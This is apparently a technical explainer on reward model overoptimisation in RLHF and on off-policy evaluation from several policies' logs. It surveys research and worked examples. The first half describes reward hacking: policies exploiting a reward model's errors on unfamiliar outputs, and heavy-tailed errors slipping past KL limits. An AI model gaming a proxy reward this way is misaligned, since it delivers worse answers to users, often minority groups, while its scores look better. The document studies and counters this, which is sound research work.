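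Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different functional forms, so the evidence for them is how well they fit the data. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then passed a strong test by predicting the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it gives an infinite slope.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Policy size hardly mattered, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

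Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a limit in nats found with one method doesn't apply to the other. The relationship between gold score and proxy score is more similar across the two methods, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score. If the gold score stops rising under best-of-N at a proxy score of 3, for example, a developer could start checking a reinforcement learning run more often when it reaches that proxy score.

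Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, choosing a KL coefficient is another way of choosing when to stop, and the developer still has to find the right stopping point.

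### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much extra data helps. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence.

Their theory treats training as choosing from a large pool of responses. The true rewards in the pool follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A higher p means that judgements made for one prompt are more useful for others. Whatever the training method,

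gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K comes from a general inequality. The average of any quantity under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the old policy. Apply this to t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. For a bell curve, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

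t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the limit as tight as possible, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit set by M follows from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one earns only an average reward. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of the 2pM responses. The best of n draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The added 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

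With p = 0.01 and M = 100,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 7.6 nats doesn't raise this limit. With 1,000,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.45 standard deviations and the useful budget is 9.9 nats. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 14%.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same form, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). They describe the two bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other, but this is true only for enormous datasets. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, even the large-sample version of the guarantee gives only 1.7 standard deviations, compared with the upper limit of 3.9. Since p is hard to measure too, the formula is more useful for adjusting a known budget than for setting one from scratch. A developer who doubles the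 data could try adding about 0.7 nats to the budget.

The theorem doesn't predict the fall in true reward either. It assumes an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy too far wastes effort but does no harm. Real reward models can be badly wrong about unusual outputs, so optimising them too far can make the policy worse.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes, used each for best-of-N selection with N up to 8,192, and recorded the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With random errors in a third of the labels, √log M still explained about 95%.

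For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root did about as well. It explained 99.0% of the variation with clean labels, and with noisy labels it explained slightly more than √log M did. The two are almost linearly related between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the experiment gives little basis for choosing between them. The results are strong evidence of sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root. The experiment covered best-of-N and an idealised form of KL-penalised training, both calculated from stored samples, and didn't include an actual reinforcement learning run.

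### When the sources disagree

In both experiments, a single gold model supplied all the labels and judged the results, so neither experiment tests a reward built from sources that disagree. The noisy labels in the second experiment were random errors around one set of preferences, which is different from two groups of judges with different preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people really want could cause more overoptimisation, which their design can't detect.

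The reliability-weighting experiments by Huang and colleagues come closer to testing whether disagreement makes the true reward peak sooner, because real raters with conflicting votes supplied the labels. But the benchmark scores described earlier are for finished models, so they don't show when the true reward peaked.

The Gao formula can at least illustrate what might happen. Suppose 70% of users share the preferences of most judges and 30% don't, and best-of-N follows a different curve for each group, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for the majority and α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 for the minority.

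| | Divergence at peak | Gain at own peak | Gain at 4.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (70%) | 6.3 nats | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| Minority (30%) | 1.4 nats | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| All users | 4.2 nats | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Stopping at the peak of the average across all users gives the minority only half of its possible gain. Beyond 5.8 nats, the minority is worse off than before training, although the majority is still benefiting. A developer who tracks only the average won't see this, so it makes sense to draw a separate curve for each group of judges.

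### Why optimisation finds the errors

Picking the highest score tends to pick answers that the reward model overrates, even if its errors average zero across all answers.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much a learned reward overrates the highest-scoring of N candidates. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, that candidate is overrated by at most √(2v log N) on average. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the limit by only 41%, while a tenfold increase in the typical error raises it tenfold. The size of the errors therefore matters much more than the number of candidates, and errors are usually largest where judgements are scarce.

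A made-up example shows how this can produce a peak. Suppose 99% of a policy's answers resemble ones that judges have seen. The true quality of these answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.3. The remaining 1% are unfamiliar. Their true quality has a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation, but the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3.

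| N | KL divergence (nats) | Winners that are unfamiliar | Average true quality of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 56% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | Over 99% | −0.2 |

When N is small, selection mostly finds good familiar answers. As N grows, the pool contains more unfamiliar answers, and eventually error inflates the score of one so much that no familiar answer can match it. The reward model is no less accurate at N = 10,000 than at N = 10, but almost all the selected answers now come from the 1% that it scores inaccurately.

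Gao and colleagues explain their two constants, α and β, in a similar way. They think noise reduces α, which partly explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, and they attribute most of β to outputs outside the reward model's training data.

### Correlated proxies

The example also shows why a strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward is not enough. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive on outputs from a base policy, usually the starting policy. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition of reward hacking is narrower than the one used so far. In the best-of-N example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality falls after 4 nats but doesn't drop below its starting level until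 16.

They prove a guarantee that depends on r and on how far the policy has moved:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average importance weight of the new policy's outputs, minus 1.

For best-of-N, χ² is exactly N²/(2N − 1) − 1 when no scores tie. If the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 4 samples has a guaranteed true gain of at least 0.44 standard deviations. The guarantee falls to 0.19 for the best of 16 and disappears above N = 21. These figures are the worst case across all true rewards with that correlation, so the usual result is likely to be better.

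The correlation also depends on whose judgement counts as the true reward. If a reward model has a correlation of 0.8 with contractors' judgements but only 0.3 with pharmacists', the guarantee for pharmacists is gone by N = 3.

The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL to outputs that used to be rare. Suppose a policy produced an exploit once in a million answers and now produces it once in a hundred. This adds about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence, because KL depends on the logarithm of the importance weight. It adds about 100 to χ², which depends on the weight itself.

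Laidlaw and colleagues therefore suggest penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. In their language-model experiment, the starting policy had an average true reward of 16.4. Training with no penalty reduced it to 9.2, while training with a penalty raised it to 16.8 for KL and 16.9 for χ². The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the experiment shows clearly that a penalty helps but not that χ² is better. Both penalised results also come from the best of several penalty strengths, which would be harder to identify without access to the true reward.

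### When a KL limit doesn't protect

A KL limit restricts how much a policy's probabilities can change, but a small change can be enough if some outputs have enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.)

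Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t². One output in a million then has an error above 1,000. If the policy raises the share of these outputs to 0.5%, the average proxy reward rises by at least 5, with a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats. Raising the share of outputs with errors above 1,000,000 to 0.0005% gives the same rise with a KL divergence of about 0.00007 nats. The average proxy reward can therefore rise by any amount under any KL limit, while almost all the policy's outputs stay the same and the true reward doesn't improve.

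Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are independent of true quality, the errors and the true reward both have light tails, and the true reward has no maximum. They doubt that errors are independent in practice. In the example with unfamiliar answers, the errors followed bell curves, which have light tails, but they were largest for the worst answers, and the true reward fell.

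"Catastrophic Goodhart" reports tests of two public reward models for heavy tails. The scores of thousands of sampled texts were mostly close to a normal distribution. The paper also describes a search for token sequences that Starling-7B, the larger reward model, would score very highly. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only 0.03. A KL penalty would easily prevent this. The result is reassuring for those two models, but it might not apply to other kinds of reward, such as the profit an agent makes in a simulated market. Capping the reward removes the danger, because no output can then have an unlimited error.

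KL limits can also fail on tasks with many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step keeps its actions close to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose can gradually move far outside the healthy range.

In this experiment, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Training with a KL penalty on individual doses gave −73.4, which was no improvement. Penalising changes in how often the policy reached each combination of glucose level and dose gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with χ². The two ways of applying the penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for a coding agent, which can make a long series of slightly unusual choices and end up in a situation that no judge has seen.

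### Reweighting old comparisons

One response to a shifting policy is to retrain the reward model for the answers the policy now gives. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) do this without new judgements. They multiply each comparison's contribution to the training loss by the importance weights of its two answers.

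In the ibuprofen example, the cautious answer had an importance weight of 3 and the short one had a weight of one third. With several wordings of each answer in the log, a comparison between two cautious answers gets a weight of 9, one between two short answers gets one ninth, and one between a cautious answer and a short one keeps a weight of 1. Training the new reward model therefore puts the most emphasis on telling cautious answers apart, which matters now that the policy mostly gives them.

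Weighting the fit helps when the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere and has to trade errors on some answers against errors on others. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, if the weights and the loss have an upper limit, the weighted fit becomes the best available for the current policy given enough data. The unweighted fit stays tuned to the starting policy however much data there is.

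In practice, they train the policy for a while, retrain the reward model with weights, then resume training the policy. They measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gold model rated the policy's summaries above reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training, 71.4% with one retraining of the reward model and 73.6% with two. The method also beat ordinary training in all the other comparisons, including a run in which GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results.

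It is less clear that the importance weights caused the improvement. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%, but moving the reference point of the KL penalty alone reached 67.5% with the original reward model. Raw importance weights also vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. Even a weight of 72 billion then becomes 1.03, so retraining uses nearly the same mix of data as before. The comparison doesn't include a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would show how much the remaining weighting contributes.

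The method needs the logging policy's probability for each answer, and Ackermann and colleagues tested it only on comparisons from a single known policy. They leave open how to include preference data from other policies. Reweighting also can't make up for answers missing from the log, such as the three-page emails.

### Collecting fresh labels between rounds

New judgements on the policy's current answers, collected over several rounds of training, can fill that gap.

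Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict that fresh labels add βd log k to the final gold score if training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds and α and β stay the same. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, going from one round to two adds 0.94, a third round adds 0.55 and a fourth adds 0.39. Fresh labels reduce the damage that β represents but don't change α, so the loss to ordinary noise remains.

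Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, though for most methods the gains became smaller after the third. A little overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method they tried.

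Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round. It also worked better than keeping the dataset the same size by sampling from every round, so at least some of the benefit must come from having more data.

Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Continuing from the previous round's policy often carried forward earlier damage, which later rounds failed to repair. A developer who continues from the latest policy therefore needs to avoid overoptimising in the first round, when the reward model is weakest.

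This experiment also used one gold model for all the labels. In a real project, the judges may change between rounds. If contractors judge the first round and pharmacists the second, it is unclear whether a change in the reward comes from the new answers or the new judges, unless both groups also judge some of the same pairs.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Another countermeasure is to score each answer with several reward models and average the results. An answer that exploits an error in one model then gains little, provided that the others don't make the same error. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

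σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

Afrin and Shihab measured this overlap and found that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, a figure that a correlation of 0.56 would produce. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent ones. Going from one model to the equivalent of 1.5 reduces both the typical error and the limit on how much the winning answer is overrated by 18%.

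They then tested panels of up to five reward models on mathematics problems, choosing among 32 answers from a very small language model. Averaging the scores of all five models selected a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, about 3 percentage points more than the average single model. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the problems, so the panel usually failed to pick a correct answer when one was available. Five other ways of using the models, including taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, gave results statistically indistinguishable from the plain average. With only 120 test problems and one weak language model, the experiment could have missed modest differences.

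Reward models in an ensemble trained on the same log will probably share its gaps, so all of them may overrate the three-page email. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward training, but did not remove errors that all the members shared.

Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a score is right. If five models all give a flattering answer 5 points, the answer may be excellent, or all five may be overrating a poor one by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. High disagreement isn't always a problem, because independent errors largely cancel in the average.

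Checking the ensemble against another AI judge may not settle the question. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of judge could reverse the conclusion. The developer needs people to judge open-ended answers.

### Stopping on held-out human judgements

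The most direct way to find the peak is to have people compare the policy's outputs with the starting policy's at several points in the run. These judges should come from the groups the system will serve, should not have supplied the training data, and should not know which policy produced which output. The developer stops when the proxy score is still rising but the judges' preference for the new policy has levelled off or begun to fall.

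The gain in Gao and colleagues' formulas depends on √KL, so it makes sense to space the checks evenly in √KL, for example at KL values of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats. With 400 comparisons per check, or 2,000 in total, the 95% interval around a win rate near 50% is about ±5 percentage points.

The estimate of the peak doesn't have to be very precise. In the best-of-N example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, any N from 34 to about 860 achieves at least 96% of the maximum gain. If two neighbouring checkpoints look equally good, the earlier one is the safer choice because it is closer to the answers the reward model learned from.

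The selection effect that causes overoptimisation can also bias the checks. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints with 400 comparisons each. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the best-looking checkpoint will on average appear 4.7 points better than it is. A second set of judgements, collected only for the chosen checkpoint, gives a fair estimate.

The overall win rate is also a poor basis for stopping because the curves for the 70% and the 30% peak at different points. The developer should calculate the win rate for each group and decide before the run which group's decline will stop it. For questions about medicines, training should stop when pharmacists begin to prefer the older answers, even if users' ratings are still rising.

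## Estimating a new policy's value from several policies' logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a target policy's value, the average reward it would earn, from outputs that other policies produced. A developer who has kept the logs of earlier policies can often use it to get a first estimate without paying for new human judgements at every checkpoint or exposing users to an untested policy that could harm them. The methods are easiest to follow when a policy chooses from a short list of actions with known probabilities, since long text outputs and human preference labels bring further problems.

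Suppose a chatbot either answers a user's question about medicines or refers the user to a pharmacist. For each question, the log contains the action, the policy's probability of choosing it, and a reward of 1 if the action solved the user's problem or 0 if it didn't.

### Reweighting one log

Statisticians call the reweighting applied earlier to the ibuprofen log the *inverse-propensity estimator*, because it divides by the logging policy's probability, or "propensity":

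estimate = (1/n) × Σ r × π(a|x) / μ(a|x)

Here n is the number of records, x is the question, a is the action and r is the reward. The target policy is π and the logging policy is μ.

For any one question, the logging policy takes action a with probability μ(a|x), and the weight then multiplies the reward by π(a|x)/μ(a|x). The two μ terms cancel:

Σ μ(a|x) × [π(a|x)/μ(a|x)] × r(x,a) = Σ π(a|x) × r(x,a)

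The right-hand side is the target policy's average reward for that question, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many possible logs.

The terms cancel only if μ(a|x) is above zero wherever π(a|x) is, which is called the *overlap condition*. Suppose the new policy sends 20% of users to a live chat with a nurse, which the old policy never did, and the chat solves 90% of their problems. The estimate will be too low by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 on average, as if every nurse chat had failed, with no sign of an error in the calculation. A developer can prevent this by giving every action a small minimum probability whenever a policy is in use.

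Overlap removes the bias, but the estimate can still be too noisy to be useful. If the new policy refers 90% of users and the old one referred 1%, each logged referral has a weight of 90, and only about one record in a hundred is a referral. Suppose that referring always solves the problem and answering never does. The new policy's true value is then 0.9, and the variance of a single reweighted reward is 0.9²/0.01 − 0.9² = 80.19, compared with 0.09 if the old policy had also referred 90% of users.

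### Why pooling logs can make an estimate worse

*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) shows that a developer can get a very poor estimate of a new policy's value by naively pooling several logs, which means reweighting each record using its probability under the policy that produced it and then averaging all the records.

In their example, each input has a good action worth 10 and a poor one worth 1. The target policy picks the good action 80% of the time, so its value is 8.2. The first logging policy picks it 20% of the time and the second 90%. A record from the first policy contributes 40 when it shows the good action and 0.25 when it shows the poor one. A record from the second contributes about 8.9 or 2 in the same cases, both closer to 8.2.

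With one record from each policy, the naive estimate has a variance of 64.27. Discarding the first policy's record reduces the variance to 4.27, even though it halves the data. Both estimates are unbiased, but the first record varies so much that the noise it adds outweighs the benefit of having more data.

For two logs, the variance formula implies that discarding the worse log improves the naive estimate whenever v is greater than 2 + s. Here v is the variance of a reweighted reward in the worse log divided by that in the better one, and s is the number of records in the worse log divided by the number in the better one. With logs of equal size, v only has to exceed 3, and in the example it is 59.

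The problem also arises with less contrived policies. Agarwal and colleagues trained classifiers on different fractions of three public datasets and used the classifiers as policies. Discarding the log of the policy less similar to the target often reduced the variance substantially, especially when that log was small and its policy differed greatly from the target.

### Dividing by the mixture

The *balanced estimator* keeps every record but changes the denominator. It divides by the logging policies' average probability for the action, counting each policy in proportion to its number of records:

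μ̄(a|x) = Σ (nᵢ/n) × μᵢ(a|x)

balanced weight = π(a|x) / μ̄(a|x)

The pooled log contains action a with an average frequency of μ̄(a|x), so the same cancellation makes this estimator unbiased.

In the chatbot example, suppose a second old policy referred 90% of users, as the target policy does, and each old policy supplied 100 records. The naive weight for a referral is 0.9/0.01 = 90 in the first log and 0.9/0.9 = 1 in the second. Because the logs are the same size, the average probability of a referral is (0.01 + 0.9)/2 = 0.455, so the balanced weight is 0.9/0.455 = 1.98 whichever policy produced the referral.

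The next table shows what the developer would see if the second log contained exactly 90 referrals. The *self-normalised* estimate is the naive estimate divided by the average weight. It has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

| Referrals in the first log | Chance | Naive | Self-normalised | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
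| 2 | 18% | 1.35 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The naive estimate depends almost entirely on whether one rare event occurred zero, one or two times, and it can give a success rate of 135%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the balanced estimator never has higher variance than the naive one when each logging policy satisfies the overlap condition. The proof relies mainly on the fact that, for positive numbers, the average of the reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average. Here, the reciprocals of 0.01 and 0.9 average 50.6, while the reciprocal of their average, 0.455, is 2.2.

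The balanced estimator also needs less overlap. Naive pooling requires every logging policy to give some probability to each action the target policy might take, but the balanced estimator requires only at least one logging policy to do so for each action. If only the second old policy used the nurse chat, the balanced estimator could still evaluate a policy that uses it. Even two policies that never randomise can provide overlap together if one always answers and the other always refers.

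In exchange, the developer needs each old policy's probability for actions that other policies took. A log normally stores each action's probability only under the policy that chose it, so the developer must keep a working copy of every old policy or have another way to recompute its probabilities.

The balanced estimator can still be worse than discarding some of the data. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, its variance is 12.43, compared with 64.27 for the naive estimator and 4.27 when using the second log alone.

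### Weighting each log by its precision

Another approach calculates a separate estimate from each log and combines them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The best weight for log i is proportional to nᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of a single reweighted reward in that log. In the same example, the variances are 252.81 and 4.27, so the first log gets less than 2% of the weight. The combined variance is about 4.2, slightly lower than without that log.

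Lai, Zou and Song (2020), in *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, point out that the same formula underlies fixed-effect meta-analysis, which combines the results of several medical trials. They extend the formula to self-normalised estimates and tasks with many steps.

The developer has to estimate the variances, which is hardest for the logs that should get the least weight. The first chatbot log has a 37% chance of containing no referrals. If it contains none, every reweighted reward in it is zero, so its sample variance is zero even though its true variance is high. The formula then gives all the weight to this log, whose estimate is 0 when the true value is 0.9.

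Lai and colleagues estimate the variances from half of the data and the value from the other half. In their simulated recommender system, this split made the weighted estimators worse than the plain ones when there was only one logging policy, because it left only half of the records for estimating the value. With five policies, weighting reduced the error of the basic and self-normalised estimators. A more elaborate version with the lowest variance in theory brought little benefit, because it had to invert large matrices estimated from the data.

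Agarwal and colleagues found no general rule for choosing between balancing and weighting by precision. In their experiments, weighting worked better when the logging policies were very different, and balancing when they were similar.

### Adding a reward model

None of the estimators so far uses patterns in how actions are rewarded, such as referrals nearly always succeeding. To use them, a developer could fit a reward model q̂(x,a) that predicts the reward for each question x and action a, then average its predictions over the target policy's actions. This estimate has low variance, but any error in the model carries over into it.

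The *doubly robust estimator* starts with these predictions and uses the logged rewards to correct them. Each record contributes

q̂(x,π) + [π(a|x)/μ̄(a|x)] × (r − q̂(x,a))

where q̂(x,π) is the model's average prediction for the target policy. The second term is the model's error on the logged action, multiplied by the balanced weight.

If the probabilities are right and the reward model is wrong, the second term is an unbiased estimate of the model's average error under the target policy, so adding it cancels that error. If the reward model is right and the probabilities are wrong, r − q̂(x,a) averages zero for every action, so the second term still averages zero despite the wrong weights.

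When both the logged probabilities and the reward model are wrong, the doubly robust estimator's error depends on the product of their errors. Suppose all the logged probabilities are 10% too low, and the reward model overrates both actions by 0.1. The balanced estimator gives 1.0 on average, and so does the reward model on its own. The doubly robust estimator gives 1.0 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.89 on average, much closer to the true value of 0.9.

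This protection still requires overlap. If no old policy used the nurse chat, no logged reward can correct the model's prediction for it. The reward model will also seem too accurate if the developer tests it on its own training records. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by splitting the log into parts and scoring each part with a model fitted to the others.

### The lowest possible variance

Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, settle the choice between balancing and weighting by showing that a third estimator is at least as good as either. They prove that the variance can't fall below V*/n in large samples, for a very broad class of estimators, where

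V* = average of [(π/μ̄)² × σ²(x,a)] + variance of v(x)

The average is over the pooled log's questions and actions. The first term comes from randomness in the rewards, where σ²(x,a) is the variance of the reward for a given question and action. The second term comes from differences between questions, where v(x) is the target policy's average reward on question x. The doubly robust estimator that uses the mixture probabilities reaches this limit if its reward model becomes accurate as data accumulate.

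The limit is the same whether or not the developer knows the logging probabilities, and knowing which policy produced each record doesn't lower it. If the developer has to estimate the probabilities, the estimate of the policy's value reaches the limit only if the product of the reward model's error and the error in the probabilities shrinks faster than 1/√n. For the estimate to approach the true value, only the reward model or the probabilities need to be right, not both.

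We can compare the methods on a less extreme version of the chatbot example, in which referrals succeed 80% of the time and direct answers 20%, so the target policy's value is 0.74. Each log still has 100 records, and all questions are equally difficult.

| Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Naive pooling | 0.40 |
| Second log alone | 0.044 |
| Balanced | 0.045 |
| Weighted by precision, with the true variances | 0.044 |
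| Doubly robust, with a correct reward model | 0.038 |

The doubly robust estimator has the lowest standard error because it removes the chance variation in how often each action appears in the log. Achieving the same standard error with the second log alone would take about a third more records. However, any method that avoids the weight of 90 achieves most of the improvement over naive pooling.

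### A correction built from the old policies

A reward model may be hard to fit when rewards are sparse or the questions are varied. Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, get some of the same benefit from the logging policies alone. For each logging policy k, the ratio μₖ(a|x)/μ̄(a|x) has an average of exactly 1 over the pooled log. If its sample average differs from 1, the log happens to contain too many or too few of some actions. Their estimator uses this difference to correct the balanced estimate. Each record contributes

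r × π(a|x)/μ̄(a|x) + Σ αₖ × (1 − μₖ(a|x)/μ̄(a|x))

The added terms average zero, so they don't introduce bias. The best coefficients αₖ solve a system of linear equations, one per logging policy, that the developer can estimate from the log. In the original chatbot example, where referrals always succeed and answers always fail, the coefficients are about −0.10 for the first policy and 1.00 for the second. Every record then contributes exactly 0.9, the true value.

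The correction works this well because two different policies can represent any pattern of rewards over two actions. In general, the remaining variance depends on how closely a combination of the logging policies can match the target policy's probabilities multiplied by the average rewards. With known probabilities and enough data, the new estimator is never worse than the naive, balanced or precision-weighted ones, but the doubly robust estimator with an accurate reward model can still do better.

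Huh and Seo tested the new method on four classification datasets with two, three and five logging policies. On a digit-recognition task where the less similar policy supplied ten times as many records as the other, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.037 with naive pooling, 0.025 with balancing, 0.015 with precision weighting and 0.007 with the new method. Across all settings, the new method had a lower error than the other three in all 276 comparisons with known probabilities and in 262 of 276 with estimated probabilities.

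These tests suit the method unusually well. Every logging policy was a blend of the target policy and random choice, so some combination of the logging policies reproduces the target exactly. The advantage may be smaller when no blend of the old policies behaves like the new one.

Huh and Seo also add the correction to a doubly robust estimator. The corrected estimator beat Kallus and colleagues' version in all 92 settings with known probabilities and in 66 of 92 with estimated probabilities. The two estimators have the same large-sample variance if the reward model is accurate, but the corrected one can remove some of the reward model's errors.

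In the tests with three and five policies, the new estimator was much more stable than the naive and precision-weighted estimators. Those two could become unstable when an estimated probability was close to zero, even though Huh and Seo had set a floor of 0.001, because a small error in such an estimate can greatly change the naive weight. In the chatbot example, if the developer estimates the first policy's referral probability as 0.001 when it is really 0.01, the naive weight rises from 90 to 900, but the balanced weight only rises from 1.98 to 2.00. The new estimator's formal guarantee, however, assumes known probabilities and a large sample.

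### Pretrained evaluators

All these methods start from scratch with each new log. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, 2026) instead uses a neural network, InCOPE, trained on thousands of simulated evaluation problems with known answers. For a new problem, the network takes a summary of the log and the target policy's probabilities, and returns an estimate without further training.

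They tested it in four small simulated settings: moving around a grid, treating tumours, dispatching vehicles and treating sepsis. The logs were short, with as few as four recorded runs. Networks trained separately for each setting had average errors 20% to 67% lower than the best of six conventional methods. In the vehicle setting, the advantage shrank with more data, and a conventional method was nearly as accurate by 24 runs.

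The estimates depend heavily on the training problems. When Yu and colleagues replaced the rewards in those problems with random ones, the error in the tumour setting rose almost sixfold. They also trained a version of the network without logs, giving it only the target policy and basic facts about the task. In the grid setting, this version's error was only 3% higher than the full network's, so most of the accuracy there came from the training problems. In the vehicle setting, its error was more than three times the full network's.

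A developer could therefore get a plausible number from such a network even when the log contains almost no relevant evidence. That may be acceptable if the simulated problems closely match the real one, but the developer can't confirm this from the log. InCOPE also assumes that each log comes from a single policy, so it doesn't yet solve the problem of combining several policies' logs.

### Checking an estimate

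The first check is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here w is a record's importance weight. The result is roughly the number of records from the target policy itself that would be equally informative. It is approximate because it ignores the rewards.

In the chatbot example, suppose the first log contains one referral and the second contains 90. The naive weights sum to 200 and their squares sum to about 8,201, so the effective sample size of the 200 records is 200²/8,201, or about 5. With these weights, the developer would learn about as much from a live trial with five users as from both logs. Balanced weights raise the effective sample size to about 111.

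A developer can also predict the effective sample size before collecting any rewards. For n records, it is about n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the target and logging policies. For the first log, 1 + χ² is 81, so 100 records give an effective sample size of about 1.2.

However, a high effective sample size can be misleading. If the first log happens to contain no referrals, the naive effective sample size rises from 5 to 120 because the one enormous weight is gone. The average weight, which should be close to 1, shows the problem: it is 0.55 overall and 0.10 in the first log. An average well below 1 means the log lacks actions the target policy would often take, so the developer should calculate the average for each log and each important type of question.

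Next, the developer should look at the largest weights. When the first log contains one referral, that record holds 45% of the total naive weight, and leaving it out lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.45. A common remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. In this example, capping them at 10 would make the estimate much more stable, but it would average 0.50, which is not the true value.

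Estimates from separate logs can also be checked against each other. If each log covers the target policy's actions, the logs all estimate the same value, and their estimates should differ only by chance. Suppose one log gives 0.62 and another 0.74, each with a standard error of 0.03. The difference of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.042, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times.

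Such a gap may mean that the recorded probabilities are wrong, that users' questions changed between the two periods, or that the rewards measure different things, for instance because contractors judged one log and pharmacists the other. The estimators all assume that the logs share the same mix of questions and the same meaning of reward, so the developer should first estimate the value separately for each group of judges.

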